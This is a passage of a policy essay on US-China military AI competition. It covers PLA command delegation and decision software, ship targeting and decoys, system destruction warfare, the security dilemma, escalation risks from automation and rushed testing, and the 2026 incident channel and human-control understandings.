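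Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future…*, consider three possible outcomes. The PLA might fully delegate, which would make it faster and harder to paralyse. It might keep centralised command and stay slow. Or senior leaders might endorse delegation while mid-level officers refuse to trust their juniors, so that some units perform well and others exceed their authority. In this third case, they expect more "skip-echelon" command, in which a senior commander bypasses intermediate levels and gives orders directly to a lower unit. According to Military Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025), the practice could also become more common if the Party kept its tight control.

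Decision support software could lead the PLA either to centralize command or to delegate it. A display that shows a general every company on the coast makes it easy to bypass the brigade. The same display in the brigade's command post might persuade the general to leave the brigade alone, since its commander now has better information and a list of sensible options. The *Wish List* contains requests that fit both uses. Exercises in which the link to headquarters fails would provide better evidence. If junior officers keep acting on the software's advice, the PLA is using it to delegate, but if they wait for the link to return, the software has mainly given the general more control.

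For now, the second outcome looks more likely. Xi has removed most of the senior commanders who might have argued for delegation, and in a force where one mistake can end a career, officers have more reason to accept the computer's recommendation than to overrule it. However, *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) finds that the regional commands created in 2016 seem to train for both central control of joint operations and some front-line initiative. Centralised software could also improve on what the PLA has now, because a mediocre officer may do better with good advice.

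Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that AI can make up for weak officers. Lim searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and counted those saying that a human commander keeps final authority over operations involving AI. The number rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Lim thinks this message contradicts the CSET researchers' argument in *Foreign Affairs* that China's leaders may use AI to compensate for an officer corps they do not trust.

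The contradiction is smaller than it seems. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so the insistence on human authority has grown little faster than coverage of the subject as a whole. The newspaper also readily accepts software that processes information and drafts options, which can compensate for weak officers without replacing them. Most of what the PLA has asked companies to build is software of this kind.

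Lim's argument about data is stronger. At the end of 2025 the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Officers who have watched their superiors disappear in the purges have a reason to report good news, and decision software that draws on readiness reports and personnel records will take in whatever they write. If a brigade reports 90 missile launchers ready when only 60 are, a planning program will assign missions to 30 launchers that cannot fire. A human planner who knew the brigade's reputation might have allowed for that. Lim found well over a hundred PLA Daily articles that discuss both AI and data integrity, but none that links the purges to false reporting and then to bad military AI. The official newspaper could hardly print that argument, so its absence is weak evidence that officers don't see the problem.

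Software might catch some of the lies, for instance by comparing reported flying hours with fuel use. But someone would have to act on the discrepancy, and that person would face the same pressures as everyone else.

The remaining bottleneck in command is therefore trust in officers and their reports. Jones and colleagues propose exploiting distrust in wartime by attacking PLA networks to create uncertainty and set commanders against commissars. Such attacks would hurt a centralised force more than one whose units are used to acting alone, which is why Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues want American plans that work in all three of their futures. They also want to keep crisis channels to Chinese military leaders open in case a unit acts without authorisation.

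### Finding ships at sea

To keep American ships away from Taiwan, the PLA has to know where they are, but the ships keep moving while the data about them travels. At 30 knots (about 56 km an hour), a ship covers roughly 28 km in 30 minutes. If the PLA doesn't know which way it turned, the ship could be anywhere in a circle with that radius, an area of about 2,400 square km. This area grows with the square of the time since the last sighting, so cutting the delay from 30 minutes to five shrinks it by a factor of 36, to about 67 square km.

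Suppose that an anti-ship missile can search a circle with a radius of 10 km, or 314 square km, when it arrives. Half an hour after the sighting, that is about 13 percent of the area where the ship might be. The missile can cover the whole area only if it arrives within about 11 minutes of the sighting. Faster data handling could therefore get a satellite image to a missile crew while it is still useful for targeting.

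But processing is only part of the delay. Suppose analysts need 25 minutes to find the ship in an image, a commander needs ten to approve the strike, and the missile flies for ten. After those 45 minutes, the ship could be anywhere in about 5,500 square km. If AI does the analysts' work in one minute, the total falls to 21 minutes and the area to about 1,200 square km, but the missile can still search only about a quarter of it. If the commander also decides in one minute, the area falls to about 390 square km and the missile can search roughly four-fifths of it. In this invented case, a quick decision matters almost as much as quick software. This is one reason the PLA's trouble with delegation affects its missiles as well as its staff work.

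AI can also narrow the search. If a program could work out the ship's heading, and the ship stayed within 30 degrees of it, the search area would shrink to a sixth of its size. But a captain who suspects this can change course. Updating the missile in flight would make its flight time matter less, but the data link would have to survive jamming.

The PLA has been working on the problem. Several requests in the *Wish List* were for software to combine data from different sensors and track surface ships. Many others dealt with routine sea traffic, based on the signals that most vessels broadcast for safety. Knowing the normal patterns helps analysts spot unusual activity. In 2020 the Rocket Force held an AI contest in recognising objects in images, including images with complex backgrounds. One of the contest's supporters was an institute that designs guidance for solid-fuelled ballistic missiles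 and, Clay believes, probably leads guidance work on anti-ship ballistic missiles. Kania describes a growing network of Chinese reconnaissance satellites that covers the region and beyond.

These pieces also have to work together. A sensor has to be looking at the right patch of sea in usable conditions, the message has to get through, someone has to approve the strike, and the missile has to pick the right ship. Probasco and colleagues found that most of the targeting requests concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few concerned assessing damage afterwards. They have no information on how any of the systems performed. Ma reports that the observers interviewed for *Peace Disease* said China's air force is far better at hitting stationary targets than moving ones.

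The problem of finding an aircraft carrier among other ships shows why deception is a better US reply to Chinese targeting software than a higher-scoring model. Suppose the search area holds one carrier and 40 merchant ships, and a program classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It will probably flag the carrier, but it will also flag about two merchant ships, so the chance that a flagged ship is the carrier is only about 32 percent. Raising the program's accuracy to 99 percent increases that chance to about 71 percent. If the US Navy then adds five decoys that look just like a carrier to the sensor, the chance falls to about 16 percent. Even software that never mistook a merchant ship for a carrier would have only a one-in-six chance of picking the real one.

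The PLA could respond with a second kind of sensor that the decoys do not fool, and the Navy would then need better decoys. American AI could help in a narrow way, by testing whether the decoys deceive image-recognition software before the Navy relies on them, but an American chatbot beating a Chinese one on a benchmark would not help the carrier. Probasco and colleagues recommend investing in ways to defeat sensors, in deception, and in resilience, meaning the ability to keep fighting after the PLA has found or hit a US target.

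With submarines, the difficulty is hearing them in the first place. A short delay matters little to the hunter, because a submarine creeping along at five knots takes half an hour to move about 4.6 km, the distance the fast ship covered in five minutes. The relevant requests were for recordings of normal ocean noise, maps of salinity, predictions of the temperature layers that bend sound under water, and software to recognise submarines from sonar. Decoys painted to fool a satellite would be useless against these methods. Jones and colleagues call submarine and anti-submarine warfare an "Achilles' heel" of the Chinese navy, though one it is working on, and recommend building large numbers of fairly cheap underwater drones to exploit it.

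### System destruction warfare

The PLA's theory of system destruction warfare connects these problems. The PLA would try to paralyse an opponent by striking the points that hold its force together, such as communication networks, sensors and command posts. Probasco and colleagues quote the Pentagon's view that this is probably China's "principal theory guiding its way of war". Multi-Domain Precision Warfare adds the use of AI to find those points.

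Kania traces much of the thinking to the 1991 Gulf War and NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999. Chinese strategists saw how much American forces gained from sharing information over networks and how much they came to depend on those networks. PLA theorists now expect command and surveillance systems to be the main targets in a war, and want to blind the enemy's while keeping their own running.

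This helps explain why China wants AI for work on ship recognition, jamming, cyber defence and satellite orbits. A carrier group relies on satellites, radar aircraft and data links. A PLA commander might do more damage by cutting the links than by hitting one escort, and would need to know which links mattered most. Similarly, the teams in the island contest that Clay describes had to disable two command posts but did not have to sink every ship.

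The obvious response for an American planner is to reduce the number of points whose loss would stop everything else. That could mean spare communication routes, crews who practise without satellites, and commanders with standing permission to act when they lose contact. China has been taking similar precautions. The PLA's communications rely on an extensive underground fibre-optic network, supplemented by satellites and short-wave radio. Kania judges that the PLA has built more redundancy into its command systems than exists in the American and NATO systems it studied.

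The theory also applies to China's own forces. Jones and colleagues recommend attacking PLA networks to exploit the weaknesses of its command, which is close to using system destruction warfare against China. Both sides would then have reason to strike command systems early, which is itself dangerous.

### What a planner learns

A US Navy planner who can fund one new programme in 2027 might learn from a ranking of national AI capability that the best Chinese models trail the American ones by some months. This suggests that the companies supplying the PLA will have good general tools and that software which fails today may work in a year or two. It does not help the planner choose between decoys, underwater drones and spare radio links.

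Working through the problems helps the planner make that choice. Decoys take advantage of the missile's difficulty in picking the right ship, underwater drones exploit a weakness in Chinese sonar, and spare links make it harder to paralyse the fleet. The planner also learns what news would change the decision. If a Chinese laboratory released the world's best language model tomorrow, every ranking would change, but the case for decoys would hardly change. Letting PLA missile commanders approve strikes in one minute instead of ten would not affect any ranking, but it would shrink the search area in the earlier example by two-thirds.

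The ranking is more useful for other decisions, such as how to divide a national research budget. An official making that decision cannot examine every military problem, and needs some idea of whether the country's laboratories and chip supply are keeping up. A general improvement in AI can also affect many military problems at once, including some that nobody has thought to study.

### Where the method can go wrong

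The evidence on purchases mostly shows what the PLA wants, not what it has received. A request for software that controls 80 aircraft shows that someone in the PLA wanted it in 2023 or 2024, but the winning company may have delivered something useless. Even a perfect match between a known weakness and a published request may show only that the PLA can describe the problem.

Analysts can also see more order in these requests than exists. Thousands of requests come from many units, each with its own budget, and a purchasing officer may just want to spend the money before the year ends. The PLA has a history of buying systems that did not fit together. Its early computerised command systems, which began with a pilot project in its missile force in 1973, could barely share information across the services, according to Kania, and in the early 2000s the PLA had to push for common standards. An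 analyst who already has a doctrine like system destruction warfare in mind can interpret almost any request for a sensor or a network as serving it.

American analysts are particularly tempted to place the United States at the centre. In *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, Morris (2026) reports repeatedly hearing people at conferences and war games ask how China would react to various American moves. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA seems to emphasise applications that would counter American advantages. The many requests about submarines and satellites make that plausible, but any navy can use fog forecasts, and seabed maps are useful for fishing and mining as well as for hunting submarines. CSET assumed that the maritime requests had a military or security purpose because the PLA had issued them. A fair test would ask readers who had not seen the hypothesis to record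 the purpose of each request in a random sample. Without the original requests, nobody outside CSET can run that test.

An analyst who starts from known problems can miss new ones. A military requests only what it can imagine, as the Royal Navy's early plans for the aircraft carrier showed. The requests in the *Wish List* stop in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, and AI agents can now do work that few purchasing officers would have thought to request then. An analyst can reduce this risk by occasionally starting from a new capability and asking which military problems it might change. This restores some of the attention to general progress that a ranking provides.

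A list of problems can also alarm readers as easily as a ranking can. The Decoder, reporting on the CSET researchers' *Foreign Affairs* article, wrote that the documents reveal "how broadly" Beijing is experimenting, and its examples included drone swarms and deepfake tools. Most of the nine thousand requests were small, however, and some were for cameras at the gates of bases. Readers could just as easily make the opposite error and conclude from *Peace Disease* that the PLA is too corrupt and inexperienced to fight. But Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, points to civilian ferries modified to launch amphibious armoured vehicles, dozens of hardened air bases and a fast-growing missile force, none of which depends on a brilliant officer corps or on AI.

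The method does not commit anyone to a softer policy, either. Probasco and colleagues want talks with China on the responsible use of decision support, but they also want the Pentagon to buy and test new technology faster, and they argue that looser export controls would help the PLA. Two of them, McFaul and Bresnick, went further in April 2026, while Congress was considering a package of bills. They used PLA procurement documents to support restrictions in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In June, Bresnick warned in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026) that the Trump administration's approach might sacrifice "long-term technological advantage" for short-term stability in relations with Beijing.

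Some of the requests named Nvidia and AMD chips, so there is demand for American hardware. By this method, though, chip controls are a good response only where computing power is the bottleneck. That may be true of ocean modelling, for which the PLA also requested large amounts of storage and computing. It is much less true of command, where the PLA is short of trusted officers and honest reports.

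## Starting from the dangers both militaries face

An American attack on PLA networks might confuse Chinese commanders, but it could also leave Beijing unsure whether its nuclear forces still work. Analysts who start from shared dangers ask how AI could make a US-China crisis worse, whichever country has the better technology. Much of their reasoning rests on the security dilemma, an older idea in international relations.

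### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis observed in 1978 that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Suppose the United States buys software that finds mobile missile launchers, because Chinese missiles threaten its aircraft carriers. If some of the launchers carry nuclear missiles, Beijing may fear losing its ability to retaliate, and may build more nuclear missiles in response. Washington then faces a larger arsenal, though neither government wanted to attack.

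Charles Glaser, another political scientist, pointed out that making a rival less secure can help, because a nervous rival may be easier to deter. The harm comes from the rival's response, which can leave the first state no safer or even less safe. Glaser concluded that arming is sometimes rational even when the rival will arm in reply, and that in other cases restraint or arms control works better. Washington has to choose without knowing Beijing's motives. If Beijing would use force against Taiwan whenever it expected an easy victory, more missiles and decoys might prevent a war, and American restraint would not. If Beijing is mainly afraid, the same purchases could make war more likely.

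Both sides can also lose because new weapons change war itself. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* gives the example of poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly out of fear of French research, and it increased suffering on both sides without giving either a significant military advantage.

Qi thinks the US-China competition is worse than a security dilemma, because each country also wants to shift the balance in its own favour. If so, neither can end the competition by proving that its motives are defensive, since some of them are not. Even so, both governments have reason to avoid a war that neither chose, and the case for managing shared dangers depends only on that common interest.

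### Why AI may sharpen the dilemma

AI makes it harder to judge a rival's strength. Two drones can look identical in a satellite photograph even if one returns to base when it loses contact and the other keeps looking for targets. A software update could turn the first into the second overnight. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Kania warns that this kind of uncertainty could lead each side to overestimate the other's progress and spend more in response.

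AI's civilian uses add to the uncertainty, because a chip sold to a Chinese company may end up with the PLA. In the Oxford master's thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) uses "distinguishability" to mean how easily a state can tell civilian uses of a technology from military ones. Kot argues that distinguishability depends on the country as well as the technology, and that it is lower where private firms are more subordinate to the state and where civilian and military industry are more closely integrated.

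Kot traces both conditions through China's history and compares them with American export controls. Under Mao, military needs dominated production in a planned economy. Today the state steers private companies formally and informally, and Xi's policies have drawn them closer to the military. Since the 1990s, American policy had been to allow exports for civilian use and refuse those that would directly and significantly strengthen the PLA. This policy depended on officials knowing which buyers were civilian. Kot finds that as this became harder to determine, Washington moved from restricting particular users towards restricting the whole country.

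American officials said the October 2022 controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment were aimed at the PLA, which had used supercomputers to help design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. Some analysts saw the controls as an attempt to stop China from becoming an advanced economy. A rule that does not separate military users from civilian ones will hurt both, whatever its purpose.

Kot acknowledges that a single case cannot establish a general theory. American officials also came to see China as a more serious rival during these years, which could have led to tighter controls even if Chinese industry had not changed. The thesis is more convincing about the form the controls took. Rivalry explains why Washington wanted to restrict Chinese technology, but the difficulty of telling users apart helps explain why it stopped relying on restrictions on individual users.

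Kot's reasoning also applies to the United States. Hegseth's strategy calls for the Pentagon to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their release, so Chinese officials have good reason to treat the next American model as potentially military.

### Automation that outruns human decisions

Suppose American and Chinese drone boats are shadowing each other near Taiwan, and each side has programmed its boats to answer a threatening move within ten seconds. A Chinese boat swerves to avoid floating debris. The software on an American boat classifies the swerve as an attack and jams the Chinese boat's radio link, and the Chinese boat responds to the jamming. If a commander needs five minutes to find out what happened, the boats can make 30 moves in the meantime.

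Each side has a reason to automate in this way because the slower side may lose its boats. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* adds that the same speed could make a war harder to stop. Political leaders who agree on a ceasefire would still have to impose it on forces that act faster than leaders can issue orders.

The worst danger involves nuclear weapons. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts fear American AI could help locate China's land- and sea-based nuclear forces, threatening its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack (its second-strike capability). Conventional and nuclear forces may also share command networks, a problem specialists call entanglement. An attack meant to disrupt conventional missile units could then look like the start of a nuclear strike, and leaders with only minutes to decide might launch before they lost their missiles. Both militaries have reasons to attack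 command systems early in a war, so the risk comes from their existing doctrine as well as from future software.

However, Yuan finds that Chinese experts are generally confident that nuclear stability can survive, because AI's role is still limited and nuclear powers harden, hide and duplicate the forces they would use to retaliate. Kania suggests that AI could even help by improving China's early warning and making its leaders more confident that they could respond to an attack. Militaries also want control over their own weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Warnings of runaway escalation therefore mostly concern forces more automated than either country is publicly known to have.

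### Testing cut short to field systems first

The V-22 Osprey shows that rushing the development of a military technology can kill people even when no AI is involved. The aircraft has tilting rotors that let it take off like a helicopter and fly like an aeroplane. The programme planned 103 tests of vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends into its own turbulent air and loses lift, but ran only 33 under schedule pressure, according to a Government Accountability Office investigation cited in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. In April 2000 a V-22 crashed after encountering vortex ring state, killing 19 service members. Four crashes during development killed 30 people in all. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had taken priority over doing all the testing they could.

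A similar cut could hide a fault in an AI system. If a fault appears in 2 percent of test runs, testers have about an 88 percent chance of seeing it at least once in 103 runs, but only about a 49 percent chance in 33 runs.

The V-22 case is better evidence of the danger of haste than of the danger of rivalry, because the pressure came from a schedule and a budget. A foreign competitor could add to that pressure, especially in wartime. Slow bureaucracy offers little protection against haste, since a programme can be slow overall and still rush a critical stage. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from idea to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

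Armed forces are also used to accidents. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the force. An officer who accepts that level of risk may also accept an unreliable AI system, without considering how other countries would interpret its failures. The V-22's faults killed Americans, but a faulty drone boat could ram a Chinese ship, and Beijing might not believe it was an accident.

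Both countries are now in a hurry, judging by the Pentagon's "speed wins" strategy and the short deadlines in PLA requests, but neither the strategy nor the deadlines show that anyone has skipped an important test.

### Decision support that misreads a crisis

A human can make every decision in a crisis and still start a war because of bad information. Both militaries want software that advises commanders. Kania warns that AI used in intelligence and command could cause leaders to misjudge an opponent even if it controls no weapon. Such systems make mistakes that no human would make, and they are more likely to err when conditions differ from those in training. A war between the United States and China would be very different from anything in the training data, because the two countries have not fought each other since the Korean War.

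Decision support can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose an alert reaches a commander from three offices, each with a 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm. If the offices work independently, the chance that all three raise a false alarm at once is 0.1 percent, but it could be as high as 10 percent if they all use the same program on the same satellite images. Yuan lists this kind of single point of failure among the factors that could influence nuclear use. An opponent, or a third party that wants a war, could cause such a failure by corrupting the program's training data.

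The two sides' errors can then reinforce each other. An American program flags fuel deliveries at Chinese bases as preparation for war, and American commanders scatter their aircraft as a precaution. A Chinese program flags the scattered aircraft as preparation for an attack, and the PLA moves its missiles. By then both warnings are partly correct, because each side is preparing for a war that it thinks the other has chosen.

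People misread crises without software too, and a program could calm a crisis by finding a report that people had overlooked. Neither military publishes error rates for its systems, so outsiders cannot tell whether decision-support software will do more good than harm. PLA authors seldom discuss escalation in recent technical journals, but they do worry about false data, which may be a practical subject for talks between the two sides.

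### What the two governments have done

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Their statement covers the most dangerous decision a machine could make, but not the software leaders would use to judge whether an attack has begun. Qi similarly argues that controlling "the button" is not enough, because AI will be part of many stages of strategic decision-making.

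The two countries had held few official talks before then. Their militaries agreed on limited confidence-building measures between 1998 and 2015, and American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Most exchanges on nuclear issues have been "track two" meetings, in which academics and other experts talk without speaking for their governments. Qi says such meetings on AI have had a tangible effect on policy, but gives no example. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) continues this unofficial work by pairing an American and a Chinese perspective on acceptable uses of AI in national security. In February 2026, both governments did not join an international declaration on responsible military AI.

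Official contact increased in September 2026. American officials proposed a system of warnings about AI incidents before Xi's visit to Washington. The White House then announced a regular dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government's announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used "AI". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

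EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) describes the channel as covering serious incidents involving each country's models, and says the governments also plan to share good practice in testing advanced models. A language model that breaks into a foreign server would presumably qualify, but a drone boat that rams a ship might not. Five days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

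Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Taken literally, the first phrase would rule out automatic defences against incoming missiles, which militaries already use, while the second would probably allow them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

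Competition continued in the same week, as Washington tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips and Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Objections and replies

Promises about software are hard to verify. During the Cold War, each side could count the other's missile silos from space, but no satellite can show whether a drone needs a human's permission to fire. Even an inspector who read the drone's code could not rule out an update the next day. Lonergan notes that the new dialogue and channel are not arms control because they have no means of verification or enforcement.

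Lonergan instead evaluates them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Some require very little verification because each side benefits from doing its part.

| Measure | What the other side would have to verify |
|---|---|
| A channel for reporting incidents | That someone answers and gives accurate information |
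| Shared standards for testing | Little, since tests also protect the country that runs them |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Secret launch procedures |
| Armed drones that turn back when they lose contact | The software on every drone |
| No attacks on nuclear forces with AI-enabled weapons | War plans and targeting systems |

China has promoted a broader rule than the last of these, under which states would agree not to use AI-enabled weapons against each other's strategic assets. This would address one of the worst dangers, but it would be very hard to verify compliance before a war.

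Qi's design for an incident channel is much easier to carry out. Its users would establish whether a dangerous malfunction was real, whether it was spreading, and whether someone had faked it, without trying to settle blame or resolve the crisis. The first message would give the time of the incident, the systems affected, any signs of deception, a preliminary view of who was responsible, and the steps taken to contain the problem. In the drone boat example, a Chinese officer could report that the boat had swerved to avoid debris and that its operators had ordered it to withdraw. The Americans could then watch to see whether it withdrew.

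The channel would still depend on trust. A government could describe a deliberate probe as a malfunction, or not answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined a call from the US defense secretary. Regular use in quieter times might help, because each side would learn whether the other's reports were usually true.

Critics also worry that China could use talks to delay American programmes or win concessions. The worry is reasonable, since Beijing suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. But delay helps China only if the United States slows down while it waits. Lonergan points out that the current arrangements do not restrain AI development in either country, and Washington tightened its chip rules during the talks. The danger would be greater if Beijing demanded looser chip controls in return for continuing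 the talks. The United States can guard against that by keeping chip controls out of the talks and continuing its own programmes whether or not China attends.

Restraint could also weaken deterrence. An American commander might want Beijing to fear that US software can find its conventional missile launchers. If Washington gave up that software while China kept building missiles to use against carriers, a war over Taiwan might become more likely. This argument is strong against some limits on weapons but weak against an incident channel, which removes no weapon from either side. Better testing can even strengthen deterrence, because an opponent has more reason to fear a system that works.

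Sharing full test results is riskier because it could expose weaknesses, but governments could instead share methods, such as how many jamming conditions a drone should be tested under before it carries explosives. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* suggests that expensive signals, such as visible investment in testing facilities, may persuade a rival better than statements do.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than other agreements on either subject. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor, so a modest understanding about AI may be more realistic than another large treaty. The easiest agreements to reach would probably rule out things that neither government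 wants to do anyway, such as letting a machine launch a nuclear weapon. Such an agreement would change little today, but could make it harder for either military to automate those decisions later.

### Whether talk of a race causes racing

Scharre advises governments to avoid talk of an "AI arms race" because it may encourage other countries to take shortcuts on testing and human control. Ó hÉigeartaigh warns of the same self-fulfilling effect. For this effect to occur, Chinese leaders must take American talk of a race as evidence of hostile intent, beyond what they can already infer from American budgets and weapons, and then spend more or test less than they otherwise would. Both steps are plausible, but Scharre does not measure how often either happens or how large the effect is.

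The effect on public opinion would be the easiest to measure. Researchers could randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same facts about Chinese drones, but use the word "race" with only one. They could then compare how much each group supported higher spending or talks with China. The experiment would not show what generals or Politburo members do.

The effect on spending is harder to isolate, because officials often use urgent language to promote programmes they already want. If military budgets and speeches about a race rose together, either could have caused the other, or Chinese missile tests could have caused both. It is also hard to isolate the effect of wording on the PLA authors who cite American strategies as reasons to hurry, since they were responding to real programmes too. The Shanghai conference participant's complaint about the Action Plan's opening line is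 better evidence that wording matters, but it is one person's view and does not show a change in Chinese policy.

Kot's account suggests that better wording would have a limited effect. If American controls tightened partly because officials could no longer separate Chinese companies from the PLA, more careful speeches would not help them do so. Chinese planners would also still see the Pentagon's request for $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare.

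Race language has not prevented official talks, either. In September 2026, the month of Trump's post about winning at AI, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the U.S. and China were discussing safeguards while Trump publicly rejected them. The two governments announced the incident channel within days. The talks might have gone further without the rhetoric, but there is no way to test this.

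The case for changing the language therefore rests more on how easy the change would be than on proof that it would work. A government can stop saying "arms race" without signing a treaty, accepting inspections or giving up a weapon. The change does have some political drawbacks, because officials trying to speed up a slow bureaucracy find urgency useful and, as Scharre recognises, may not want to describe the technology as unready.
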